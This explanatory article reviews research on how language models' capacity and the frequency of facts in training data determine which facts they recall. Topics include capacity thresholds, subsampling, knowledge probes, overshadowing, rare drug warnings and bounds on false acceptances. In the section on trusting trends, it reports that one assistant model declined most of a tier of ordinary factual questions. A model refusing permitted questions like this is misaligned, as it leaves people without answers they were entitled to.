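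Simple reasoning tasks show thresholds too. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, and mixed the result with FineWeb-Edu. Models again failed until they were large enough or the share of mathematics was high enough. Those that succeeded had learned a method, since one run reached 60 percent accuracy on new problems after seeing less than 5 percent of the 99 million possible ones. In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60 percent after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples.

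The knapsack argument explains these results less well. A method for finding the largest number in a list should save many more bits than it takes to store, so an ideal learner would store it early. But part of the method may save nothing, and gradual training can take a long time to find the whole method.

### How fast the threshold falls

Better evidence for a capacity limit comes from how the threshold changes with model size. Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some far more frequent than others, which together made up 1 percent of the training text. They defined each model's threshold as the frequency of the most frequent group on which its accuracy was below 80 percent.

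The threshold fell with model size M as 1 ÷ M^1.152. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, which is one more than the exponent for the fall in FineWeb-Edu loss over the same range of models. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger learns facts about 14 times rarer, compared with about 19 times in the theory. This is good agreement for a theory that ignores the details of training, but the gap widens as the difference in model size grows. For a model a hundred times larger, the factors are about 200 and 370.

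Gu and colleagues also looked for the pattern in released models, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts in Wikidata. They could not practically count how often each fact occurs in the training text, so they used the monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page instead. For each model, they estimated the minimum popularity at which it correctly answered 60 percent of questions about subjects at least that popular. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell along a straight line when plotted against model size on logarithmic scales, as a power law requires, though the slope differed between families.

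Gu and colleagues fitted a single line to 30 models from these families and Llama 3, and it also predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models, which they had left out. But the fit is loose. When they used the line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95 percent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

### Syntax first, then facts in order of frequency

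In most text, facts appear at many different frequencies. Pan and colleagues' theory of this case treats each sentence as a piece of knowledge expressed in some grammatical form. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters, however long the text, but the knowledge keeps growing. Each new sentence either introduces a new fact or repeats an earlier one, and facts that have already come up often are more likely to be repeated. This process produces a few very frequent facts and a long tail of rare ones.

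They then ask how much of the loss an ideal learner could still avoid after N sentences. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

K ÷ N^(1−a) + S ÷ N,

where K and S measure the complexity of the knowledge and the syntax, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the tail is heavier. With a = 0.7, a hundredfold increase in text shrinks the syntax term by a factor of 100 and the knowledge term by a factor of only 4. The learner therefore masters syntax early and spends the rest of training on facts.

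Pan and colleagues saw the same order when they trained small models on invented biographies that appeared with unequal frequency. The loss first fell for all facts, frequent or rare, as the models learned the form of the sentences. It then fell for the most frequent facts, and later for the rarer ones.

This part of the theory concerns the order of learning and would hold for a model with unlimited capacity. Pan and colleagues find where a finite model stops learning by calculating the best way to divide M bits among facts when the fact at rank k has a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ k^(1/a). Facts up to a cut-off rank roughly proportional to M get some of the bits, and those beyond it get none. The frequency at that cut-off therefore falls as 1 ÷ M^(1/a), while the avoidable loss falls as 1 ÷ M^(1/a − 1). The first exponent is one more than the second, as in the rule of Gu and colleagues.

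Pan and colleagues compared loss curves for FineWeb-Edu with curves for artificial data, and estimate that 1/a is between 1.35 and 1.5 for the knowledge in these web pages. A model ten times larger would then learn facts 22 to 32 times rarer, a somewhat larger factor than Gu and colleagues calculated.

The cut-off also showed up in their experiments, where a model with 7.2 million parameters always got facts wrong if they appeared fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made through the data. Larger models learned rarer facts, both in the biographies and on PopQA after training on FineWeb-Edu.

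When every person appeared equally often, the loss instead stayed almost flat as models grew, dropped sharply at a certain size and then levelled off. This could still be consistent with the steady decline that Gu and colleagues derive for equally frequent facts, because a straight line also looks flat at first and then steep when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Pan and colleagues explain the drop by noting that no person stands out, so small models don't master anyone, and once models are large enough they learn some attributes of nearly everyone at once.

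Ordinary text contains much besides syntax and recurring facts, such as the exact wording of a particular page. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and measured unintended memorization as the amount of text grew. With little text, the models stored details of individual passages, and the total rose until it reached capacity. With still more text, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. The paper's models range from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

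The knapsack argument predicts this change. In a dataset of a thousand passages, the peculiar wording of one passage makes up a thousandth of the text and may be worth storing. In a dataset of a million, it makes up only a millionth, and a pattern that many passages share is worth far more. But part of the measured fall occurs simply because the small model falls further behind the larger reference model as the dataset grows.

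Two other measurements don't depend on the reference model. As the dataset grew, loss on unseen text fell, rose and fell again (a pattern called double descent), and the second fall began around the point where the data exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to save space by using what they have in common. They also tested how often a model could complete a passage after seeing its beginning. With enough training data, the success rate for training passages fell to the rate for passages the model had never seen. By then, the models were completing passages because the text was predictable.

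### Ideal learners and real ones

Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that facts are random, independent and equally frequent, and that loss on web text follows a power law. It also assumes that the facts share no information with the web text, so a model can't work out a person's birthplace from anything else it has learned. The theory treats every bit alike, but some facts are harder to get entirely right than others. When biographies made up 40 percent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled 46 percent of the birth cities but only 17 percent of the birth dates. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to blur in a source like Wikipedia, which contains many kinds of facts and explanations, each with its own threshold.

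The most important assumption is that the learner allocates its capacity optimally. Real training adjusts parameters in small steps and may never reach the best allocation. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It compares how much information a model's internal representations carry about the input with how much they carry about the text that follows. An ideal compressor would keep only what helps prediction. Over pretraining, the versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters moved close to this ideal, while the version with 1 billion parameters slowly drifted away from it. The measure concerns the model's representations of its input, so it doesn't show whether the parameters contain the right facts. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume optimal allocation in the small models that researchers use to study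 capacity.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that whenever the facts in the training data contained more information than a model could hold, the model recalled fewer facts than its capacity allowed. The shortfall was worse when some facts appeared much more often than others.

Some of this could happen even in an optimal learner, because minimizing loss and maximizing the number of correct answers are different goals. For example, a model with room for 500 bits might be trained on 100 equally frequent facts of 10 bits each. It could store 50 facts completely and answer half of all questions. It could instead store 5 bits about every fact, which would narrow each answer from 1,024 possibilities to 32 and make about 3 percent of its guesses right. The loss is the same in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the first. The effect of skewed frequencies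 is harder to explain with an optimal learner, which should store the most frequent facts until it is full and end up with just as many.

### Fitting in more facts by changing the data

If facts go missing because each one is too small a share of the text, a developer can raise that share without enlarging the model. One way is to add more copies of the fact-rich data, but this can weaken the model's general language ability. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies to 30 percent for a model with 410 million parameters, its average score on five general language tests fell by 2.1 percentage points, and it still recalled the facts only at chance level. They propose two other remedies.

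The first is random subsampling, which discards some of the facts at random. If a dataset contains S equally frequent facts, each fact's share of the full mixture is proportional to r ÷ S, so halving S with r fixed doubles the frequency of each remaining fact. The table shows the results when Gu and colleagues removed some of the 1.28 million people but kept the share of biographies at 20 percent. The last column divides the second by the first and shows roughly how much the model learned about the remaining people.

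| People kept | Facts recalled, out of the original set | Facts recalled, out of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% | 94% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 71% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Discarding almost half of the people raised the share of the original facts the model retained from practically zero to about 40 percent. Keeping slightly more people undid nearly all of the gain.

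These runs also help to answer the objection about exposures, because a biography's share of the text mattered more than the number of times it was repeated. With 56.25 percent of the people, the model trained on each biography about 90 times and learned most of the facts. In the longer run with all 1.28 million people, it trained on each one about 200 times and learned nothing.

These results don't show that the facts pushed anything else out. The loss on web text was nearly the same in the run that learned 40 percent of the facts (2.687) as in the run that learned about 1 percent (2.688). But the learned facts took up only about 3 percent of the model's capacity, assuming 2 bits per parameter, so any damage elsewhere might have been too small to notice.

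The second remedy is to restate facts compactly. A paragraph about an actress has perhaps a hundred tokens on her career and only a few on her birth date. Gu and colleagues added short records of just a name, a birth date and an occupation to a set of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, and reduced the number of passes to keep the total tokens the same. They continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture that was 10 percent biographies, including the added records. Adding records equal to 10 percent of the original biography tokens roughly doubled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned 4 times as many birth dates. With records equal to 30 percent, the frequency roughly tripled and the model learned 20 times as many. Scores on general language tests hardly differed from those of a model trained on the biographies without the records. Subsampling half of the people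 also gave a fourfold gain on this dataset.

Both remedies work best for facts just below the threshold, where a small increase in frequency makes a large difference. A fact that appears a thousand times too rarely would need far more repetition, and every added token displaces other data from the mixture.

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye and colleagues select training data more deliberately, using only the model's training loss to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. Their method skips facts that the model shows no sign of learning and emphasizes rarer ones that it can learn. On partly artificial data, this brought recall up to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters learned 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with standard training, without losing general language ability. It matched a model with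 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

If a gain of 30 percent was enough for the smaller model to catch up with the larger one, then under standard training, ten times as many parameters had added only about 30 percent more facts. The larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, should have room for ten times as many facts as the smaller one, so it probably still had spare capacity and needed more exposures to the facts or a better training procedure.

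These methods increase the number of facts a model knows by preventing it from learning certain others. Random subsampling selects the excluded facts at random, and Ye and colleagues' method selects them by how hard they are to learn, but neither takes into account how much a fact matters.

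## How well does frequency predict what real models know?

In controlled experiments, researchers decide how often each fact appears in the training data. For most released models, nobody outside the developer can count those appearances, so researchers estimate frequency from measures such as page views or citations. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues showed that models answer questions more accurately when more training documents mention the subject, and Mallen and colleagues found that models are reliable only on popular subjects. Two studies from 2026 test how rarity and model size together affect what models know.

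### Recalling scholarly references

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service looked up the 8,913 references and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with catalogue records. Correct details raised a reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic, and Smith and colleagues multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. They estimated how much material on each topic the training data contain by counting the works on it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The counts range from 32, for preventing school dropout in rural areas, to 8.6 million, for energy.

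They fitted a formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Quality rises with the logarithms of model size and the number of works, quickly in the middle of the range and slowly at either end. The formula gives a model with 70 billion parameters a score of 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.57 on a topic with a million. A model ten times larger scores 0.70 on the topic with 10,000 works.

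Model size and topic frequency together explain 60 percent of the variance in scores across the 16 models and 24 topics. Size alone explains 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. Within single model families, the two explain 74 to 94 percent, but each family has only three to six models, and a line easily fits so few points. Training accounts for some of the remaining variance. For example, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05.

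Rare topics remain hard even for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion, and both figures lie far outside the range of the fit. The comparison between topics is also a little unfair, because a model can recall any ten of more than a million papers on climate change, but ten is nearly a third of the 32 papers on rural school dropout.

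Citation counts come closer to measuring how often the training data mention a particular paper. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size lowered the median by a factor of about 2.2. Gu and colleagues found that the same increase lowered the threshold frequency by a factor of 14. Both results can be right, because a model asked for any ten references will tend to name famous ones, so their median citation count is a poor guide to the rarest paper the model could recall.

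The study is observational, and newer models differ from older ones in their data as well as their size. Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded the service that graded the references. The other authors tested the service against human judgments. In their test, it never accepted a fabricated reference as real, though it failed to confirm some real ones that contained errors.

### Signal and interference

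Smith and colleagues base their formula on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space with N dimensions has room for only N directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for a great many more that are nearly so. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, then reading out that concept gives

rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + the sum of ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ over all other concepts j,

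where the brackets measure how far two directions overlap. The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √N, or 0.01 in a space of 10,000 dimensions.

Suppose that training makes the signal grow as a power of the concept's frequency f. The model can then recall the concept when

f^b > 1 ÷ √N,

where b is a positive constant. Taking logarithms gives b log f + ½ log N > 0. If N grows as a power of the number of parameters, size and frequency enter as a sum of logarithms, as they do in the fitted formula. Smith and colleagues present this as a motivation rather than a proof. They chose the logistic curve because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1, and other mechanisms could produce similar data.

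In the knapsack theory, facts below the threshold get no capacity, whereas under superposition a rare fact can leave a trace too weak to read. The results look gradual. The service fully verified 72 percent of the references from the largest Llama 3.1 model and 30 percent of those from the 8-billion-parameter version, and many of the others were real papers with a wrong year or journal. The smallest Llama model kept naming the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. A weak signal could explain such errors, but the knapsack theory could also explain them if the model stored a work's title and left out the year.

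### Questions in seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, tests models with 1,400 questions about many kinds of facts, such as when an institution opened or what a computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. No reference model could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

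After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li compared accuracy with size in 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91 percent of the variance in accuracy. Li also estimated each model's size from its accuracy, using the relationship found in the other models. Of these estimates, 72 percent were within a factor of two of the actual size.

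In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67 percent of the variance in accuracy, and the number active on each token explained 41 percent. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments, in which seldom-used experts still added storage. But the gap between these percentages overstates how much better total parameters predict accuracy. The replication *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) points out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that a narrow range makes any predictor look weaker. In the first version of Li's study, the typical error in estimating a model's size was 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones.

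### Skills get cheaper, arbitrary facts do not

Small models have become much better at many tasks. One attempt to quantify this, the Densing Law, holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every three and a half months. Li tested whether this applies to facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In this sample, a tenfold increase in size was worth 14.9 points of accuracy. Under the Densing Law, models of a fixed size should therefore gain

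14.9 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points per month.

Recall at a given model size showed no measurable improvement over time. The estimated gain was 0.13 points per month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Slow progress is still possible, since 0.33 points per month would add about 4 points a year, as much as making the model 1.8 times larger. But the data rule out the rate implied by the Densing Law, which would match the gain from making the model 11 times larger each year.

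Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for other tests:

| Test | What it asks | Open-weight models | Gain per month at a given size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions that require reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions that require more reasoning than MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
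| SimpleQA | Short questions about facts | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | Facts in seven tiers of obscurity | 93 | 0.09 |

Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but arbitrary facts can't. A network can carry out the same skill in many ways, some with far fewer parameters than others, and better data and training methods can lead a model to a smaller one. But if a college might have opened in any of 500 years, specifying the right year takes about 9 bits, and better training can't lower that number.

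This argument implies that each fact needs some minimum capacity, but it does not show that models are already close to that minimum. Ye and colleagues got a small model to learn 1.3 times as many facts just by selecting its training data, so at least that model had been using more capacity per fact than it needed. The flat trend describes how developers trained models over those three years. A developer who cared more about obscure facts could perhaps have trained a model of the same size to retain more of them.

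### How far to trust the trend

When sorting the questions, Li dropped about 15 percent of them because a larger reference model failed where a smaller one succeeded. Some were probably ambiguous, but others may have concerned facts that the smaller model's training data happened to cover better, and removing those makes accuracy follow size more closely. Leaving models out of the fit does not correct for this, because the questions stay the same. SimpleQA did not go through this filter, and size still explained 90 percent of the variance in its scores, though for only ten models.

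Refusals are another problem, because they count as wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 percent, down from 73 percent for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, it declined to answer 85 percent of the questions, compared with 15 percent for the older model. Most of the drop is probably due to more refusals rather than less knowledge. If newer open-weight models also decline more often, refusals could hide an improvement in what they store, which would weaken the case for a flat trend.

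Li is chief scientist at Pine AI, which makes AI assistants, and produced the study with the company's tools. In a reply to the replication, Li wrote that an AI agent had generated the paper and code in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before release. The replication found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. A later version does not penalize wrong answers and gives wide ranges.

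The flat trend held up much better. It remained when the replication compared models only within the same company or family, left out the reference models and changed the scoring. The relationship between size and recall also remained for open-weight models, whose sizes are public, though correcting the scores made it looser.

### Counting the fact rather than the subject

Some facts about a famous subject can still be obscure. For the most prominent entities in Li's questions, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Thousands of pages may mention a bridge, but few state when it opened. Models did better on journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, probably because every citation of an article repeats the journal's name.

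Whether a model knows a fact about someone also depends on how distinctive the person's name is. Li found that models recognized computer scientists with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names, after controlling for citations. Citation measures explained only about a third of the variation in how many models recognized a researcher. Li suggests that recognition depends on how many documents state the specific fact about the specific name. This refinement is sensible, but Li infers the number of documents from other measures instead of counting them, so it has not yet been tested directly.

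### Rare facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can store a fact without being able to produce it, so even an exact count would not predict answers perfectly. Calderon and colleagues applied their test for retrieval failures to 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not reliably recall a quarter to a third of them without first reasoning in writing.

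Popularity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed fifth. It could recall 85 percent of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages, but only 63 percent of those from the least viewed. Written reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for facts from the least viewed pages and by 11 for those from the most viewed.

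Storage matters more in small models. The share of facts that Gemma 3 had not encoded fell from 85 percent in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter version. Wikipedia facts are also fairly prominent compared with those in Li's hardest questions. Written reasoning did not help on those questions, which would make sense if models had never stored most of the answers.

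### When a fact appears in training

The knapsack theory doesn't account for the order of the training data, but order can determine whether a model keeps a fact. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into ordinary web text. They chose at random whether each one appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the result.

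The models memorized the inserted texts less well when the whole corpus grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens and the number of repetitions stayed the same. The theory predicts this, because each text made up a smaller share of the data. But the repetitions were also further apart, so the models had more opportunity to forget each text before seeing it again.

Wei and colleagues trained six further models, each with 1 billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens, to separate the effect of when a text appears from the effect of how often it appears. They inserted all the texts during only one part of training. The finished model did not retain texts inserted in the first quarter, but when the texts were inserted in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained on them throughout. Model size and the number of repetitions were the same in each case, so a shortage of capacity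 cannot explain the difference. Later training probably overwrote what the model had learned early on.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that data seen later in training have more influence on a model's behavior. A rare fact that appears near the end of training may therefore survive when a more common one from the beginning does not, which is the opposite of what one would predict from how often each fact appeared.

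### Competition from better-known facts

A model can also get a fact wrong because it resembles a more common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. If a model has often read "Happy New Year" and only occasionally "Happy Groundhog Day", it may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", because the shared word "Happy" makes the common answer more likely.

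To measure the effect, they trained models on artificial sequences in which the common pattern appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the rare one. They took the rate at which a model wrongly gave the common answer to the rare prompt, and divided it by the rate at which it correctly gave that answer to the common prompt. This relative error rate R grew with the logarithm of the ratio P between the two frequencies:

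R = α log(P ÷ P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants. The frequency of the rare fact alone is therefore not enough to predict an error. One must also know how common its rivals are.

The error rate also rose with the logarithm of model size. Limited capacity does not easily explain this, since a larger model has more room for both patterns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalize more strongly from the common pattern. But their data were mostly random tokens in a rigid format, and larger models did better on the rare facts in Smith and Li's questions. In ordinary use, the extra knowledge seems to outweigh any increase in overshadowing.

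Wrong answers from released models also often name something more popular than the correct answer. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40 to 70 percent of them did. This evidence is limited because plain guessing would give a similar result. If the correct answer is obscure, almost any name a model can come up with will be more popular.

### When the prompt contradicts the fact

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, a model that has stored "Warsaw" may answer from memory or follow the prompt. Earlier work on small models suggested that they answer from memory more often for countries that text mentions frequently. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and found a clear effect of this kind in 17. The effect was absent in Qwen3 models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.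 These models trained on 36 trillion tokens and may have seen even the least-mentioned countries so often that further repetition made no difference. Another possible explanation is that the word counts used to estimate frequency did not match the training data.

The wording of the question often mattered more than the country. In one of the Qwen3 models, replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points, although the model's parameters and what it had stored about the country were the same in both cases.

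## What happens to rare facts that matter for safety?

People with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, must not take the common antibiotic ciprofloxacin because it can make the weakness worse. Doctors call such a condition a contraindication. Suppose a model that hasn't learned this fact assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible contraindications for the drug. Storing the fact then takes log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Storing the title of the song that won a television contest also takes 10 bits if 1,024 songs were equally likely to have won. The frequencies below are invented for illustration.

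| | Drug warning | Winning song |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to store it | 10 | 10 |
| Appearances in the training text | 4 | 2,000 |
| Total bits saved in training | 40 | 20,000 |
| Result of a wrong answer | Possible serious injury | A lost quiz point |

Only the first three rows affect pretraining. A model with room for only one of these facts lowers its loss most by storing the song, which saves 500 times as many bits. The loss does not measure what happens to a person who acts on a wrong answer.

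Important facts are sometimes frequent in text, because people write a lot about common dangers. But Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found in *LABEL* that general texts cover the benefits of drugs better than their dangers. For each of 574 drugs, they took three approved uses and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a medical database, and searched for them in the drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 research abstracts. Together, these sources mentioned 29 percent of the uses and 16 percent of the contraindications. A drug's fame can't explain the difference, because the study compared uses and contraindications of the same drugs. Official US drug labels mentioned 24 percent of the uses and 23 percent of the contraindications.

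Warnings like these are facts that a model should know. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model is a separate problem.

### Why a missing fact comes out as a guess

A model that lacks the ciprofloxacin warning still assigns probabilities to the words that could follow "Ciprofloxacin must not be given to people with". It was trained on many sentences of this form, so it predicts the name of a condition. If it spreads its probability over hundreds of conditions, those probabilities show its uncertainty, but the reader sees only the condition it outputs, worded as fluently as a correct answer.

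Guo and Li recount experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies. A model with 253 million parameters was right about 40 percent of the time on people who appeared only four times in the training text. A model with 7.2 million parameters, trained on the same text, got almost all of these people wrong but still wrote grammatical profiles with made-up details. The larger model did better either because it had more room for facts or because it needed fewer exposures to learn them.

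Catching such errors by asking the model how confident it is in each statement also takes memory, as Guo and Li's main theorem shows.

### The memory needed to reject false claims

Guo and Li consider a large collection of plausible statements, of which a small, randomly chosen fraction is true. The model sees all the true ones in training and then gives every statement a confidence between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of its confidence over true statements and μ_N the distribution over false ones. The theorem states that the model must store at least

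KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂ (μ_K(x) ÷ μ_N(x))

bits per true statement, and that the best possible model comes arbitrarily close to this as the collection grows. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. It is zero if true and false statements receive the same spread of scores.

Suppose a model gives confidence x* to every true statement and to a fraction q of the false ones, and rejects the rest outright. The sum then has a single term, log₂ (1 ÷ q). A counting argument gives the same result. Picking one statement out of u takes log₂ u bits. If we know which statements the model accepts, about qu of them, picking one of those takes only log₂ (qu) bits. The model must supply the difference, which is log₂ (1 ÷ q) bits.

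As an earlier section described, this pattern is the best use of memory under the usual loss, and it leaves some false statements with the same score as the facts. How high that score is depends on the training. If the true statements as a group have λ times the weight of the false ones as a group, minimizing the loss gives

x* = λ ÷ (λ + q).

If true and false statements have equal total weight and the model stores 3 bits per fact, q is 1/8 and the confidence is 0.89. If each statement had equal weight instead, the false ones would far outnumber the true ones, and the model might give even true statements a confidence near zero. The balance of the training data therefore determines whether the model gives high or low confidence to both the facts and the falsehoods it can't distinguish from them.

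Guo and Li saw signs of this in small transformers they trained on random strings. The models scored some false strings as highly as the true ones. When Guo and Li gave the true strings more weight, the models recognized more of them but also accepted many more false ones.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the result to models that miss some of the facts. They measure memory in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. If a model's confidence scores carry at most R nats of information per fact, and it accepts a share α of the true statements, then the share β of false statements it accepts satisfies

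β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α)) ÷ α),

where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). If the model accepts every true statement, α is 1, h(α) is 0 and the bound becomes

β ≥ e^(−R).

This is the earlier rule, q = 2^(−b), expressed in nats, so a model needs at least 6.9 nats (about 10 bits) per fact to keep false acceptances to 1 in 1,000. If it may miss half of the facts, the minimum falls to about 4 bits. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false acceptances only by making the model miss more facts.

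Even a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Rayeed and colleagues used 11,788 diseases from PrimeKG, which links drugs to diseases. At that rate, a model that checked one drug against all of them would wrongly accept about 12 diseases as contraindications. Reducing that number to one would take 13.5 bits per fact.

The 30,675 contraindications listed in PrimeKG would take up very little of a language model's capacity. At 13.5 bits each, they come to about 415,000 bits, which about 200,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of parameters. If models don't know these facts, it is because training used the capacity for something else or never taught them the facts.

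The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. If the statements are warnings, accepting a false one leads to a needless warning, while missing a true one can leave people exposed to a danger. A model that recognized every true warning and accepted a few false ones would usually be safer than one that missed some true warnings. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this outcome, because statements in ordinary text aren't labeled true or false.

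### Rules and facts draw on one budget

Arbitrary facts also have to share a model's memory with general rules. Xu and colleagues call facts atomic if they must be stored one by one, and composite if they follow from atomic facts by a rule. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that knows the rule can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother without storing that fact.

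They prove that the information a trained model holds about its training data is the sum of three parts:

- information about the rules;
- information about the atomic facts that the rules don't supply;
- information about which examples happened to be in the training set.

If the total is at most C, then whatever goes to the first and third parts is unavailable for the second. For a model that accepts all n atomic facts, the bound on false acceptances becomes

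β ≥ exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen) ÷ n),

where C_rule is the least information that learning the rules requires. C_gen is the least information about the choice of examples that is consistent with the gap between the model's performance on training examples and on new ones.

If a model has 10,000 bits and uses them all to store 1,000 atomic facts, it can keep false acceptances to about 1 in 1,000. If rules take 3,000 of those bits, only 7 bits per fact remain, and the rate is at least 1 in 128. A rule may still be worth storing, because it can replace thousands of composite facts. For this reason, a warning that holds for a whole class of drugs takes few bits to store, while an exception for a single drug needs bits of its own.

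To test the idea, Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on invented family-style relations. They counted how many false atomic statements a model would accept if its threshold were low enough to accept every true one. In one comparison, each training set had the same number of atomic facts, 24,704, and the same number of composite facts, but the composite facts followed 16, 256 or 6,400 different rules. Models of a given size accepted more false statements when there were more rules, and larger models accepted fewer. In another comparison, the share of composite facts in training ranged from 25 to 95 percent. Small and medium-sized models generally did best at intermediate shares, and large ones were less sensitive to the share.

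The comparison of rules is the better test of competition for capacity because the amount of training data stays the same, but its measure has a weakness. The threshold is the lowest confidence that the model assigns to any true statement, including composite ones. When 6,400 rules share the same composite facts, each rule has only about four examples, so the model may learn some rules badly. One badly learned composite fact would lower the threshold, and more false atomic statements would pass it, even if the model had stored the atomic facts just as well as before. Xu and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and did not measure how many bits went to rules and how many to facts.

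### When the model has to answer

In the results so far, a model can reject a claim. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, published in September, assume instead that it must answer every question. There are N questions, each with K possible answers, and the correct answers are random. The model sees M of them in training and stores what it learned in B bits. Wang and colleagues prove that its error rate is at least

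(M ÷ N) × δ(B ÷ M) + (1 − M ÷ N) × (1 − 1 ÷ K).

The second term comes from questions the model never saw, on which it can only guess. The first comes from questions it saw but stored imperfectly. Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, and one finds it by solving

r = log₂ K − h₂(D) − D log₂ (K − 1)

for the error rate D, where h₂(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D, in bits.

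A fact with 10 possible answers takes 3.32 bits to store perfectly, so a 160-bit memory has room for 48 facts. If the same memory has to cover 500 facts, each has 0.32 bits and the model gets at least 65 percent of them wrong.

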